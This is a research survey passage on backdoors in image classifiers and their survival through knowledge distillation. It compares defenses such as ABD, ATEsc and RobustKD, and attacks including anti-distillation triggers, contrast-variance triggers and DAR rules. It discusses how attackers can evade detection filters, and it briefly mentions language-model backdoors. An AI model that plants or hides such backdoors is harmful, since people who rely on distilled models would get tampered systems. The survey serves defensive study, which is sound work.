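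The students learned the useful task less well than students of ordinary teachers, and they picked up the teachers' behavior on the second kind of image. One test trained the teacher to classify CIFAR-10 photographs and to fail on images of digits. The images that CMI generated from this teacher mixed features of photographs and digits, although the generator had received no digits. The evidence that the search moves toward inputs on which a teacher has learned to behave differently is more direct here than for ordinary triggers.

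Hong, Chen and colleagues blame two of the ingredients described above. The batch-normalization layers record statistics of a mixture of both kinds of image, which the generator has to match. A student that has learned only the useful task also disagrees with the teacher most on the other kind, so searching for disagreement produces images of that kind. Both effects are unusually strong in these teachers, because their training maximizes the difference in how they treat the two kinds. Ordinary data poisoning only attaches a label to the trigger, so these results are closer to a worst case than to a typical backdoor.

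Most of this evidence comes from 32-by-32-pixel images. The main exception is Hong and colleagues' test on PubFig, a dataset of public figures' faces, with a ResNet-34 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. After 10,000 epochs, the student's accuracy was 87.1% and the ASR of the Trojan watermark was 88.6%. The risk therefore extends beyond CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but one trigger on one face dataset is little evidence of how common it is. There appears to be no comparable test on the full ImageNet, where data-free methods are harder to run.

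A defender today could instead use a diffusion model, the kind of system behind most image generators, to generate pictures of each class. If the diffusion model works from text descriptions alone, the suspect teacher has no influence on the images, so the trigger-finding argument doesn't apply. The images should then behave much like photographs of the same classes from another source, though this is an inference, as there seems to be no published experiment that distills a backdoored teacher on diffusion-generated images. The advantage would disappear if the defender used the teacher's outputs to guide the generation or to select images that the teacher classifies with high confidence.

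The diffusion model also has to be trustworthy. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack in which a diffusion model produces pictures that match the user's request but hides a trigger in those of the target class. A classifier trained on these pictures learns the backdoor. Distillation corrected Ma's relabeled deer, but it might not correct this, because the pictures with the trigger do show the target class, and even a clean teacher would assign them to it, as the attacker wants.

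## Filtering suspect inputs and repairing the student

Hong and colleagues designed Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), a defense for distilling on foreign or generated images, either of which can pass on a backdoor. It requires only the teacher. A filter reduces the influence of suspicious inputs while the student trains, and a repair step near the end of training removes any backdoor that got through.

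### Scoring inputs by shuffling channels

*Randomized Channel Shuffling* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced channel shuffling to test whether a whole model has a backdoor. Hong and colleagues use it to test single inputs.

A convolutional layer passes its channels to the next layer in a fixed order, and the next layer's weights depend on that order. In the road-sign teacher, one channel might respond to red and another to round outlines, and later layers combine the two into "stop". After a shuffle, the next layer applies weights meant for another feature to the roundness signal. Most images activate many channels in the deep layers, so the shuffle ruins the prediction. A trigger strongly activates only a few channels, which increasingly outweigh the image's other features in successive layers. Hong and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the trigger's path through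 these few channels to the target class may survive the shuffle. The argument is loose, because a random shuffle can move those channels too.

They shuffle the last five convolutional layers of the teacher $T$ and combine three shuffled copies into one model, $\tilde T$. The score of an input $x$ is

$$s(x)=\ln D_{KL}\big(\tilde T(x)\,\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score means that shuffling barely changed the output, so the input is suspicious. In the road-sign example, the teacher gave a plain stop sign probabilities of 0.946, 0.047 and 0.006 for stop, speed limit and warning. If the shuffled model gives it 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score is about 0.9. The teacher gave the stickered sign 0.001, 0.999 and 0.000. If the shuffled model gives it 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the score is about −1.0.

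Hong and colleagues found that the score separates triggered images from clean ones with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.984, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered image scores lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.4% of the time. That test used real images with and without a known trigger. During distillation, the filter is applied to patches and generated textures that belong to neither group, so 0.984 is probably optimistic for actual use.

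### Using the filter during distillation

The filter uses a simple rule during training. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if the teacher and the shuffled model have the same top answer for $x$, and 0 otherwise. On patches or other fixed images, the student minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(1-\phi(x)+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\phi(x)\big)\,D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\Big]$$

so a suspicious input counts only $1/\alpha$ as much as an ordinary one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10 and the transfer data contains both road signs. The half-trained student's divergence from the teacher was 0.10 on the plain sign and 0.42 on the stickered one. The shuffled model has a different top answer from the teacher for the plain sign, which keeps its full weight. For the stickered sign both models answer "speed limit", so its loss shrinks to 0.042. Without the filter, the stickered sign contributes four times as much to the loss as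 the plain one. With it, the stickered sign contributes less than half as much.

Hong and colleagues reduce the weight of suspicious inputs instead of deleting them because they worry that a smaller dataset would lead to overfitting. The rule also mistakenly flags some clean images. With ten classes, even if the shuffled model answered clean images at random, it would agree with the teacher on about a tenth of them.

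When a generator $G$ makes the images, as in ZSKT and CMI, the filter acts on the generator:

$$\max_G\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)+\alpha\,\phi(x)\,D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,\tilde T(x)\big)\Big],\qquad x=G(z)$$

The first term, as usual, rewards the generator for finding images on which teacher and student disagree. The second rewards the generator for changing a suspicious image until the shuffled model's top answer differs from the teacher's, at which point the term is zero.

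### Checking that a shuffle works

Some random shuffles fail to expose a trigger, and the defender has no triggered images to test them on. Hong and colleagues therefore look at how the scores are distributed. They run ordinary data-free distillation for a short time and store the inputs, 50 batches for ZSKT and 100 for patches. Then they compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores, and the tail ratio, which is the share of inputs that score below $\mu-3\sigma$.

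If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.1% of inputs would lie that far below the mean. Hong and colleagues accept a shuffle if the tail ratio is at least 2%, because such a large group of unusually stable inputs suggests that the shuffle has picked out the backdoor. Otherwise they shuffle again, up to eight times. In their tests, 22% of shuffles passed, so a defender needs about five tries on average, and all eight would fail about 14% of the time.

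The check can also reject a good shuffle. Suppose a share $p$ of the stored inputs carries the trigger, and the scores form two tight groups. The low group then lies $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations below the mean, which is 4.4 if $p$ is 5% but only 2 if $p$ is 20%. The check can therefore pass only if the generator puts the trigger in fewer than 10% of the inputs. A teacher without a backdoor should also fail the check, so the defender can't tell from a failure whether the teacher is clean. After a failure, ABD continues with ordinary distillation and relies on the repair step.

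### Repairing the student

The filter does nothing about soft labels that carry a trace of the backdoor on harmless-looking inputs. Hong and colleagues address this with self-retrospection, which looks for a backdoor in the student itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{KL}\big(S_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $\delta$ for a single perturbation of limited size that applies to all the images. Each training step has four parts:

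1. Start with random noise as $\delta$.
2. Change $\delta$ by gradient steps, usually ten, so that adding it to the images changes the student's outputs as much as possible.
3. Estimate how the best $\delta$ would shift if the student's weights changed, since a new student has a new weak point.
4. Update the student's weights to match the teacher on the transfer data and to ignore $\delta$.

If the road-sign student has learned the rule about yellow stickers, a yellow patch is an efficient way to change its answers, so the search may find a similar patch. Training then makes the student classify a stop sign the same way with and without the patch.

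*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced this kind of two-level optimization for repairing backdoored models, and its method worked with as few as 100 clean samples. ABD has no clean samples, so it compares the student's outputs only with each other and needs no labels. Hong and colleagues run the repair during the last few epochs, after the student has learned most of the task.

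They skip the repair if the filter has already lowered accuracy by more than five points. The defender therefore needs a small labeled set for testing, though not for training.

### What ABD gains and costs

The table shows Hong and colleagues' results for selected triggers. The dataset is CIFAR-10 unless the row names another.

| Distillation method and trigger | Undefended student, accuracy / ASR (%) | Student with ABD, accuracy / ASR (%) |
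|---|---|---|
| ZSKT, BadNets grid | 71.9 / 96.9 | 68.3 / 0.7 |
| ZSKT, Trojan watermark | 82.7 / 93.9 | 78.2 / 22.5 |
| ZSKT, Trojan 3×3 square | 80.9 / 96.8 | 71.7 / 33.3 |
| ZSKT, Blend | 77.0 / 74.4 | 71.5 / 23.1 |
| ZSKT, invisible (ℓ2) | 82.0 / 0.3 | 70.7 / 1.9 |
| ZSKT, BadNets grid, larger teacher | 84.2 / 4.6 | 76.9 / 10.7 |
| ZSKT, BadNets grid, GTSRB | 87.0 / 99.5 | 78.4 / 13.0 |
| CMI, Trojan watermark | 89.1 / 99.0 | 79.8 / 8.0 |
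| CMI, BadNets square | 88.3 / 95.9 | 83.2 / 6.0 |
| Single-picture patches, Trojan watermark | 82.3 / 100 | 62.3 / 21.8 |
| Single-picture patches, BadNets grid | 79.8 / 99.6 | 78.2 / 14.5 |

Over all ten triggers under ZSKT, ABD cut the average attack success rate from 48.3% to 10.3% but lowered average accuracy from 78.3% to 72.3%. The watermark, the Trojan 3×3 square and Blend still worked on between a fifth and a third of the triggered images.

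ABD can also lower accuracy when there is little or no backdoor to remove. The ℓ2-invisible backdoor had hardly passed to the undefended student, but ABD lowered that student's accuracy by 11 points. For the grid backdoor with the larger teacher, ABD lowered accuracy by 7 points, and the attack success rate rose from 4.6% to 10.7%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell these cases from those where ABD is needed.

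Accuracy fell most on patches with the watermark, by 20 points, and the trigger still worked 21.8% of the time. Distilling the same teacher on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images did better on both measures, with 77.5% accuracy and an 11.1% attack success rate. With ABD, the CMI students were more accurate than students of similar teachers distilled on the 10,000 clean images, and their attack success rates were about three points lower. This is the best evidence that data-free distillation from a backdoored teacher can be made reasonably safe, though it covers only two triggers.

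ABD adds little computation. Hong and colleagues report that ZSKT with ABD takes 1.03 times as long to run as ZSKT alone for the BadNets grid on CIFAR-10.

### When each part fails

Hong and colleagues tested the filter and the repair separately under ZSKT to find out what each contributes. They left out the tail check, so the filter might use a bad shuffle.

| Defense | BadNets grid, accuracy / ASR (%) | Trojan watermark, accuracy / ASR (%) |
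|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 / 87.8 | 82.7 / 93.9 |
| Filter only | 67.2 / 0.3 | 79.0 / 57.0 |
| Repair only | 68.3 / 76.2 | 79.7 / 44.1 |
| Both | 68.3 / 0.7 | 78.2 / 22.5 |

The filter stopped the grid trigger almost entirely from the start of training but left more than half of the watermark trigger's effect. Hong and colleagues attribute the watermark result to an unlucky shuffle. Repair alone lowered the grid's attack success rate by only about 12 percentage points. They attribute this to the search finding whichever perturbation changes the outputs most. The grid is not the strongest one, so the student learns to ignore some other pattern while the grid continues to work.

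The results with both parts match the main results exactly, even though the main procedure includes the tail check. The experiments therefore don't show how much the check improves the outcome.

### Teachers that separate triggered inputs more sharply

Hong, Chen and colleagues found that ABD fails when the attacker plants the backdoor by non-transferable learning, which pushes the teacher's features for clean and triggered images far apart. They distilled ResNet-34 teachers into ResNet-18 students with CMI and ran ABD using its published code. They also tested their own filter, ATEsc.

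| Method | Blend, accuracy / ASR (%) | Sig, accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.5 / 100 | 90.2 / 100 |
| CMI, undefended | 50.5 / 99.9 | 46.0 / 100 |
| CMI with ABD, filter only | 37.5 / 99.8 | 34.8 / 100 |
| CMI with ABD, both parts | 16.4 / 98.1 | 37.8 / 100 |
| CMI with ATEsc, filter only | 68.3 / 48.0 | 67.1 / 100 |
| CMI with ATEsc, full method | 59.7 / 19.0 | 46.9 / 32.2 |

ABD likely fails because this training changes the features as a whole, so the backdoor doesn't have to depend on a few channels that survive a shuffle. Hong, Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation.

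ATEsc makes use of the separation itself. Clean images lie near the boundaries between classes, because the teacher has to tell similar classes apart. The triggered images form a cluster far from any boundary, so a small change to the pixels rarely alters the teacher's answer. For every generated image, the program does the following:

1. It records the teacher's top answer.
2. It changes the pixels in small steps, within a fixed limit, to make the teacher abandon that answer. This is a standard attack called projected gradient descent.
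3. If the answer changes, the image goes into a fragile group, and the student learns to match the teacher on it.
4. If the answer stays the same, the image goes into a robust group, and the student learns to differ from the teacher on it.

The student's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{fragile}}\big[D_{KL}(S\,\|\,T)\big]-\min\Big(1,\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{robust}}\big[D_{KL}(S\,\|\,T)\big]\Big)$$

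where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The minimum caps that term at 1, because the student could otherwise reduce its loss without limit by disagreeing ever more strongly with the teacher.

Hong, Chen and colleagues tested ATEsc on 12 combinations of four triggers and three generation methods. Dropping the robust images without training against them left the attack success rate above 96% in 11 of the 12. They explain that some generated images are fragile but still contain a weak version of the trigger, so they pass the filter and the student learns the backdoor from them. The full method lowered the average attack success rate to 29%, but the students' average accuracy was 63%, compared with about 90% for the teachers.

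The runs behind these averages varied widely. For the BadNets grid with the NAYER method, the attack success rate averaged 68.5% with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. Since a rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, such a large spread means that some runs removed the backdoor and others left it almost intact. A defender who distills once and can't measure the attack success rate would not know whether the backdoor survived.

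All the backdoored teachers in this experiment came from non-transferable learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether ATEsc would beat ABD on ordinary poisoned teachers, which ABD was designed for.

### Cleaning the features that the student copies

Other defenses change the teacher's signal rather than the inputs. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender has clean, labeled images but that the teacher's backdoor survives distillation on them. Its method, RobustKD, applies to feature distillation, in which the student copies the outputs of the teacher's inner layers.

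It relies on an observation about those layers. On CIFAR-100, the features of backdoored models varied more than those of clean models, typically by at least 30%. Chen and colleagues think that a backdoored model concentrates on the region where a trigger would be, which makes its activity less even. They add a correction to the teacher's features $F$ at each layer,

$$F' = F + p\,m$$

where $p$ is a tensor of the same size as $F$ and $m$ sets the strength of the correction. The method starts from the average features of several clean images. It then adjusts the correction to lower the variance of $F'$, while a cross-entropy loss on the true labels keeps the corrected features useful for the clean task. The student learns from $F'$ instead of $F$.

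The table gives the attack success rates for a CIFAR-100 teacher (WideResNet-28-4) backdoored with cheatKD, an attack designed to survive distillation. For the last column, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the defense and added a loss that keeps the teacher's feature variance low.

| Student | Ordinary feature distillation, ASR (%) | RobustKD, ASR (%) | RobustKD, attacker knows the defense, ASR (%) |
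|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-16-4 | 96.13 | 13.32 | 16.14 |
| WideResNet-28-2 | 94.05 | 10.94 | 19.43 |
| WideResNet-16-2 | 90.17 | 4.32 | 14.42 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.58 | 3.31 | 12.86 |

RobustKD lowered the students' accuracy by one to four points against the standard attack. It worked best when the defender corrected all the distilled layers. When the defender corrected only the last layer, at least 69% of the backdoor remained in one student.

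The method chooses $m$ by training a student, measuring its clean accuracy and ASR, and repeating until both stop changing. A real defender can't measure the ASR and would have to fix $m$ in advance. This matters less because Chen and colleagues found that the method works across a range of values, with 0.1 the best. It is also unclear why the method works. Their explanation concerns the region where the trigger appears, but the defender computes the correction on clean images, which contain no trigger.

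*BeDKD* (2025) is a related defense for text models. Its student starts as an exact copy of the backdoored teacher and trains on a small amount of clean and poisoned text, so that it keeps the ordinary behavior and loses the backdoor. Like ATEsc, BeDKD uses the teacher as a negative example on suspicious inputs. It requires poisoned text, whereas ABD and ATEsc need only the generator's output.

### What the filters assume about the trigger

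Most input filters look for predictions that stay the same under a disturbance that should change them. ABD tests for this by disturbing the network, and ATEsc by disturbing the pixels. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes two other filters. STRIP, an older method, overlays random images on the input and measures how much the model's predictions vary. TeCo compares predictions as it corrupts the input in different ways and with increasing severity. A defender could run either of these on a pool of photographs before distilling. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes the same behavior in object detectors, where a triggered detection persists however the image changes.

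The filters differ in the kind of trigger they can catch.

| Method | What it assumes | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Channel shuffling (ABD) | The backdoor runs through a few channels | A backdoor spread over many channels |
| Self-retrospection (ABD) | One small pattern works on every image and is the strongest such pattern | Weaker patterns, warps, triggers that vary by image |
| Pixel attack (ATEsc) | Triggered inputs lie far from any class boundary | Triggered inputs close to a boundary |
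| STRIP | The trigger still works under an overlaid image | Triggers that depend on the rest of the image |
| Removal of suspicious regions (Februus) | The trigger covers a small area | Patterns over the whole image |

Only the last of these methods requires a trigger that is small in the image. Channel shuffling requires a trigger that activates few channels, which a pattern covering the whole image can still do. This may be why ABD handled some spread-out triggers well, though the watermark got past one shuffle. The ten triggers Hong and colleagues tested did not include a warp such as WaNet or a trigger that varies by image, so ABD's performance against those is unknown.

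An attacker can also use the right-hand column as a rough guide, since they control the teacher's training and can add a penalty for whatever a known filter measures. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) reports this kind of evasion against channel shuffling in its original use as a test for whole models. The test's AUC on one kind of hidden backdoor was 0.469, slightly worse than guessing.

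Evading a filter can weaken the attack. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) tested an attacker who knew its filter and trained a detector to behave equally consistently on clean and triggered images. The penalty for being detectable rose as the backdoor improved, so the attacker evaded the filter only in part and lost much of the attack's strength. The attack on RobustKD also gained only a few points for some students. But these researchers were testing their own defenses, and a determined attacker might find a better compromise.

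Filters that look for a backdoor in the teacher may also miss tampering aimed at the student. The images that Ma planted in the transfer data fooled a clean teacher, which has no trigger channels that shuffling could expose. Pixel changes calculated to move an image across a class boundary often leave it near that boundary, so ATEsc would probably put such images in the fragile group and train on them, though this is untested.

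An attacker can also avoid using an artificial trigger. In the attack by Lee, Kim and colleagues, some clean images already satisfy the backdoor rule, so a filter has no added pattern to find.

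## Teachers whose backdoors survive clean data

The attackers who used conventional triggers on ImageNet did not plan for distillation, and the students ended up clean. De Muri and colleagues found that existing language-model backdoors also transfer poorly, and then built one that survives distillation. An attacker who expects the victim to distill can choose a trigger that ordinary images already contain, so that even untampered transfer data includes triggered inputs. Alternatively, the attacker can train the teacher so that its soft labels on trigger-free images contain some information about the backdoor. In both cases, the defender can follow the clean-data procedure correctly and still get a backdoored student.

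### Rehearsing the distillation

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, were the first to train a teacher whose backdoor was meant to survive distillation. The attacker doesn't know which student the victim will use, so they train a stand-in. The stand-in learns to copy the teacher on clean images while the attacker adjusts the trigger and the teacher, until the stand-in also assigns triggered images to the target class. In the road-sign example, the attacker would recolor the plain yellow square with whatever pattern most reliably pushes the networks toward "speed limit".

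In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) build a teacher that classifies triggered images correctly but whose students do not, so a platform that scans uploaded models for backdoors has nothing to find. The attacker trains the teacher to classify both clean and triggered images correctly, while making a stand-in student distilled from it assign triggered images to the target class. The teacher's weights affect the stand-in only through distillation, so the attacker has to estimate how a small change in the teacher would alter the resulting student. A simpler version started from a teacher with the backdoor of Ge and colleagues and fine-tuned it until the correct class narrowly beat the target class on triggered images, but the backdoor often failed to reach the student. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that developers should test every distilled student for backdoors,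 even if the teacher has passed a check.

### Contrast as a trigger

Liu and colleagues do not need a stand-in. Their trigger is the variance of an image's pixel values after conversion to grayscale, which is high when the image has strong contrast. The attacker gives the target label to the roughly 1% of training images with the highest variance. Later, raising any image's contrast until its variance passes the same threshold sets off the backdoor. Each image needs a different change, so Neural Cleanse and similar methods have no fixed pattern to recover.

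A trusted dataset also contains high-contrast photographs, which the teacher assigns to the target class, and the student learns to do the same. Liu and colleagues also built a version that leaves all labels unchanged and perturbs some images of the target class, so that the network learns to rely on variance to recognize them. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Model | CIFAR-10, labels changed | CIFAR-10, labels unchanged | GTSRB, labels changed | GTSRB, labels unchanged |
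|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 99.7 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 98.5 |
| Student, same architecture and dataset | 99.5 | 94.3 | 85.3 | 96.0 |
| Student, different architecture | 99.8 | 95.1 | 100 | 95.2 |
| Student, CINIC-10 images | 99.1 | 98.8 | – | – |
| Student, similar but not identical task | 99.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 94.4 |

Four other attacks, among them WaNet, had ASRs between 0.1% and 3.5% in the same students.

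To explain the result, Liu and colleagues derive that variance has about the same distribution in every dataset once the images are standardized. They treat an image's pixels as independent draws from one normal distribution, which is a poor model of photographs. It would make the variance of 32-by-32 images differ by only about 4%, while real photographs range from almost uniform to high-contrast. The attack doesn't depend on this derivation and only needs the trusted dataset to contain some images with variance above the threshold.

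A defender could discard images with extreme variance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this but say an attacker can choose another statistic, such as one computed from the image's frequencies or a few pixel positions.

### Gentle fine-tuning

Wang and Zhao targeted the soft labels. They conjectured that a high learning rate separates the backdoor from the clean task, which suggests that a low one would tie the two together. They started with a clean CIFAR-10 teacher and chose as the trigger a faint perturbation that hardly affects clean models. Then they fine-tuned the teacher on images with the perturbation at several learning rates and distilled each result on a separate half of the training data.

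| Learning rate for planting the backdoor | Teacher ASR (%) | Student ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in original training | 100 | 3.64 |
| One tenth | 100 | 33.52 |
| One hundredth | 99.87 | 97.43 |

All three teachers respond to the trigger almost every time, so testing them with it would not reveal which backdoor will transfer. Wang and Zhao think slow updates work the trigger into features that clean images also use. The teacher's probabilities on clean images then shift slightly, and the student copies the shift.

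Results from varying the victim's settings support this account. The student's loss gave equal weight to the teacher and the true labels. Lowering the distillation temperature from 3 to 1, which shrinks the small probabilities, cut the student's ASR from 96.00% to 21.09%. Lowering the teacher's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 cut it from 97.43% to 18.51%. Neither change reduced clean accuracy by as much as one point. A defender with labels could therefore weaken this kind of backdoor with little loss of accuracy, though an ASR of about 20% is still far too high.

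The attack did not need a specially designed trigger. With a 5×5 white patch, the student's ASR was 75.26% after ordinary distillation and up to 91.42% with two other methods that copy more than the output probabilities. The same patch raised the share of images that a clean teacher assigns to the target class by only 0.59 percentage points. The backdoor can pass to the student even if no clean image contains the patch. A conventional trigger is therefore harmless to the student only if the attacker also trained the teacher in the conventional way, and a defender who downloads a teacher doesn't know how it was trained.

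Results varied more on 50 ImageNet classes, where the students' ASRs ranged from 69.70% to 98.54% depending on the student's architecture and the distillation method. The backdoor was also easy to remove from the teacher before distillation. Neural attention distillation lowered one teacher's ASR from 99.97% to 5.76%. It also lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87.97% to 70.67%, but a student distilled from the repaired teacher using labels reached 85.73% accuracy with an ASR of 3.34%. Wang and Zhao think the small shifts that carry the backdoor are too fragile to survive such a repair.

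### Triggers that work on any model

Wang and Zhao also object to the earlier work with stand-in students. They argue that a trigger an attacker optimizes until it fools two networks may be a universal adversarial perturbation, which could fool a student that had not inherited the backdoor.

To test this, they added each trigger to images and ran the images through a student of a clean teacher. The table compares that student with the student of a backdoored teacher. Each student is a MobileNet-V2 network that learned from the true labels and its ResNet-34 teacher's probabilities.

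| Dataset and trigger | Student of a clean teacher, accuracy / ASR (%) | Student of a backdoored teacher, accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ge and colleagues | 90.33 / 95.64 | 80.34 / 91.62 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang and Zhao | 90.33 / 3.73 | 89.79 / 97.50 |
| ImageNet-50, Ge and colleagues | 76.29 / 0.77 | 51.99 / 62.02 |
| ImageNet-50, Wang and Zhao | 76.29 / 2.49 | 75.72 / 81.43 |

On CIFAR-10, the trigger of Ge and colleagues worked slightly better on models without a backdoor than on models with one, so the objection holds there. The objection fails on ImageNet-50, where the same method produced a trigger that did nothing to clean models. The student's ASR of 62.02% must have come from the teacher, but that teacher was badly damaged, with a clean accuracy of 27.34%, and few people would download it. These figures come from Wang and Zhao's re-implementation, since the original code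 is not public, and they limited the trigger's strength, so the original may do better.

Two further experiments by Wang and Zhao are less conclusive than they look. When they weakened the trigger of Ge and colleagues until it had no effect on clean models, the student's ASR fell from 91.62% to 6.71%. But the teacher's ASR had also fallen, to 8.09%, so there was no backdoor to transfer. The experiment shows only that this method cannot plant a weak trigger. They also simplified the attack by Chen, Li and colleagues by removing the stand-in and only training the teacher to ignore a strong perturbation. The students did not learn to ignore it, and it worked on up to 88% of their images. With a weak trigger instead, the student's ASR was about 2%. A strong perturbation is thus enough to produce a dormant teacher and a vulnerable student, though the full method might still add something.

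### A rule found in the clean data

Lee and colleagues, whose ImageNet students lost all four conventional backdoors, designed their own attack around the support of the transfer data. They call it discover-and-relabel, or DAR. Instead of inventing a trigger, the attacker looks for a pattern that many clean images already come close to. Let $\phi(x)$ be one aspect of an image, $p^*$ the pattern and $d$ a distance. The rule is

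$$\mathcal{R}(x)=\mathbf{1}\big[\,d(\phi(x),\,p^*)<t\,\big]$$

which is 1 when the image is within distance $t$ of the pattern and 0 otherwise. The attacker sets $t$ so that a chosen share of images satisfies the rule, gives those images the target label, and leaves every pixel alone. To use the backdoor, the attacker replaces that aspect of a new image with $p^*$.

Suppose that 5% of road-sign photographs have plain gray asphalt in the bottom right corner. An attacker labels them all "speed limit", and the teacher learns to associate a gray corner with that label. It then also classifies a stop sign with a gray square in the corner as a speed-limit sign. If a defender collects new photographs, about 5% of those will have gray corners too. The teacher will label them "speed limit", and the student will learn the same rule from ordinary photographs.

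Lee and colleagues tested two choices of $\phi$. In spatial DAR, $\phi$ is a 4×4 patch of pixels in the corner of the image, and 5% of images satisfy the rule. In frequency DAR, $\phi$ is the image's lowest frequencies, which record the coarse layout of light and dark, and 3% of images satisfy the rule. On ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, the student trains on more than 36,000 images that satisfy the frequency rule in every epoch.

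| Teacher and student | Accuracy, student of a clean teacher (%) | Spatial DAR student, accuracy / ASR (%) | Frequency DAR student, accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 70.50 | 68.52 / 96.23 | 70.08 / 96.65 |
| ResNet18 to a ResNet18 with half the channels | 61.89 | 59.43 / 94.83 | 60.61 / 98.96 |
| ResNet50 to EfficientNetV2-B0 | 76.69 | 74.61 / 89.89 | 76.73 / 84.64 |
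| ResNet50 to DeiT-Tiny (a transformer) | 74.18 | 72.48 / 88.42 | 74.16 / 96.19 |

Conventional triggers reached at most 0.98% in the first two pairs. Frequency DAR hardly affected the student's accuracy in three of the four pairs, so a defender comparing accuracies would see nothing wrong. The attack depends on how closely the student copies the teacher. In the second pair, lowering the teacher's weight in the loss from 0.7 to 0.5 cut spatial DAR to 52.51% but left frequency DAR at 94.82%.

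### Changing the transfer data

If the student learns the rule from clean images that satisfy it, whether the student inherits the backdoor should depend on the transfer data. Lee and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and distilled it on four other sets of images.

| Transfer data | Spatial DAR, student ASR (%) | Frequency DAR, student ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, photographs of everyday scenes | 100 | 100 |
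| Computer-rendered images (OpenGL) | 94.76 | 100 |
| 50 ImageNet classes, including the target class | 94.68 | 99.96 |
| The same kind of subset without the target class | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rendered images worked poorly for distillation, and the students reached only about 15% accuracy. Students this weak might assign almost any image to the target class, and a comparison with a student distilled from a clean teacher would have shown whether they did.

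The last two rows are the strongest evidence for the support explanation. Students trained on either subset reached 85% to 89% accuracy, but the backdoor transferred almost completely with one subset and not at all with the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that removing the target class also removed the clean images that support the rule.

Lost support may not be the reason for this result. Lee and colleagues found that images satisfying the spatial rule are spread fairly evenly over the classes, so most of them should still be in the transfer data after one class is removed, and the teacher should still assign them to the target. An ASR of exactly 0.00% suggests that the student never predicted the target at all. Lee and colleagues don't say whether the student could still output the removed class. If it couldn't, the result was certain in advance. If it could, the true labels, which made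 up 30% of the loss and never named the target, may have taught it to avoid the class, much as Hinton and colleagues' student became biased against the missing 3s. The experiment shows that the transfer data can stop this backdoor, but it doesn't isolate the cause.

### Inside the network

Lee and colleagues also analyzed the channels of conventional backdoors. On clean images, the four main channels of each conventional backdoor ranked at the 21st percentile or lower among ordinary channels. The main channels of spatial DAR ranked at the 79th percentile in the teacher and the 45th in the student, and those of frequency DAR ranked at the 28th in the teacher and the 71st in the student.

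The 28th percentile is not far above Blend's 21st. The difference is clearer with the top eight channels instead of four: frequency DAR's teacher is at the 52nd percentile and Blend is still at the 22nd. The clean images evidently use the channels that carry the DAR rule, so training a student to copy the teacher's answers on those images may lead it to form similar channels.

Wang and Zhao's objection applies to DAR too, and Lee and colleagues tried to answer it by blurring and compressing the triggered images. On a ResNet50, a universal adversarial perturbation worked on 82.90% of unaltered images, 25.94% after a mild blur, and 0.18% after heavy JPEG compression. Both DAR triggers worked on more than 99% of images in all three conditions.

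This shows that DAR's triggers are robust, but not that a clean model would ignore them. Blur and JPEG mainly remove fine detail, and frequency DAR changes only coarse structure, so its trigger would survive whether or not the model had a backdoor. The test also does not appear to involve a student, since the ASRs without blur match those of the backdoored teacher. An experiment on 100 ImageNet classes gives better evidence. The attacker chose three target classes in turn, and frequency DAR students had ASRs of about 97% for all three, while spatial DAR students had ASRs between 79% and 86%. The search for the pattern doesn't use the target class, so a pattern that fooled clean models would push them toward whatever class it resembled rather than the one the attacker picked. There is no direct test, which would add the DAR trigger to images given to a student of a clean teacher.

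### Defenses against DAR

A defender could try to repair the teacher before distilling it. Lee and colleagues ran seven defenses on backdoored ResNet50 models, using 1% of the ImageNet training set for the defenses that need data.

| Defense | Spatial DAR, ASR afterwards (%) | Frequency DAR, ASR afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 35.2 | 99.8 |
| Fine-pruning (removes inactive channels, then fine-tunes) | 43.6 | 100 |
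| SAU (adversarial unlearning) | 99.8 | 100 |
| CLP (removes channels that react too strongly to small changes) | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| OTBR (merges the model with a pruned copy) | 100 | 100 |
| STRIP (rejects suspicious inputs) | 83.1 | 38.4 |
| Spectral signatures (rejects inputs with unusual features) | 99.2 | 100 |

CLP, which needs no data, completely removed spatial DAR from both the ResNet50 and the ResNet18. No defense tested removed frequency DAR from the ResNet50. Fine-tuning cut frequency DAR's success rate to 3.0% on the ResNet18, but accuracy fell from 68.17% to 54.7%. STRIP partly worked on the ResNet50 but let through 95.8% of the attacks on the ResNet18.

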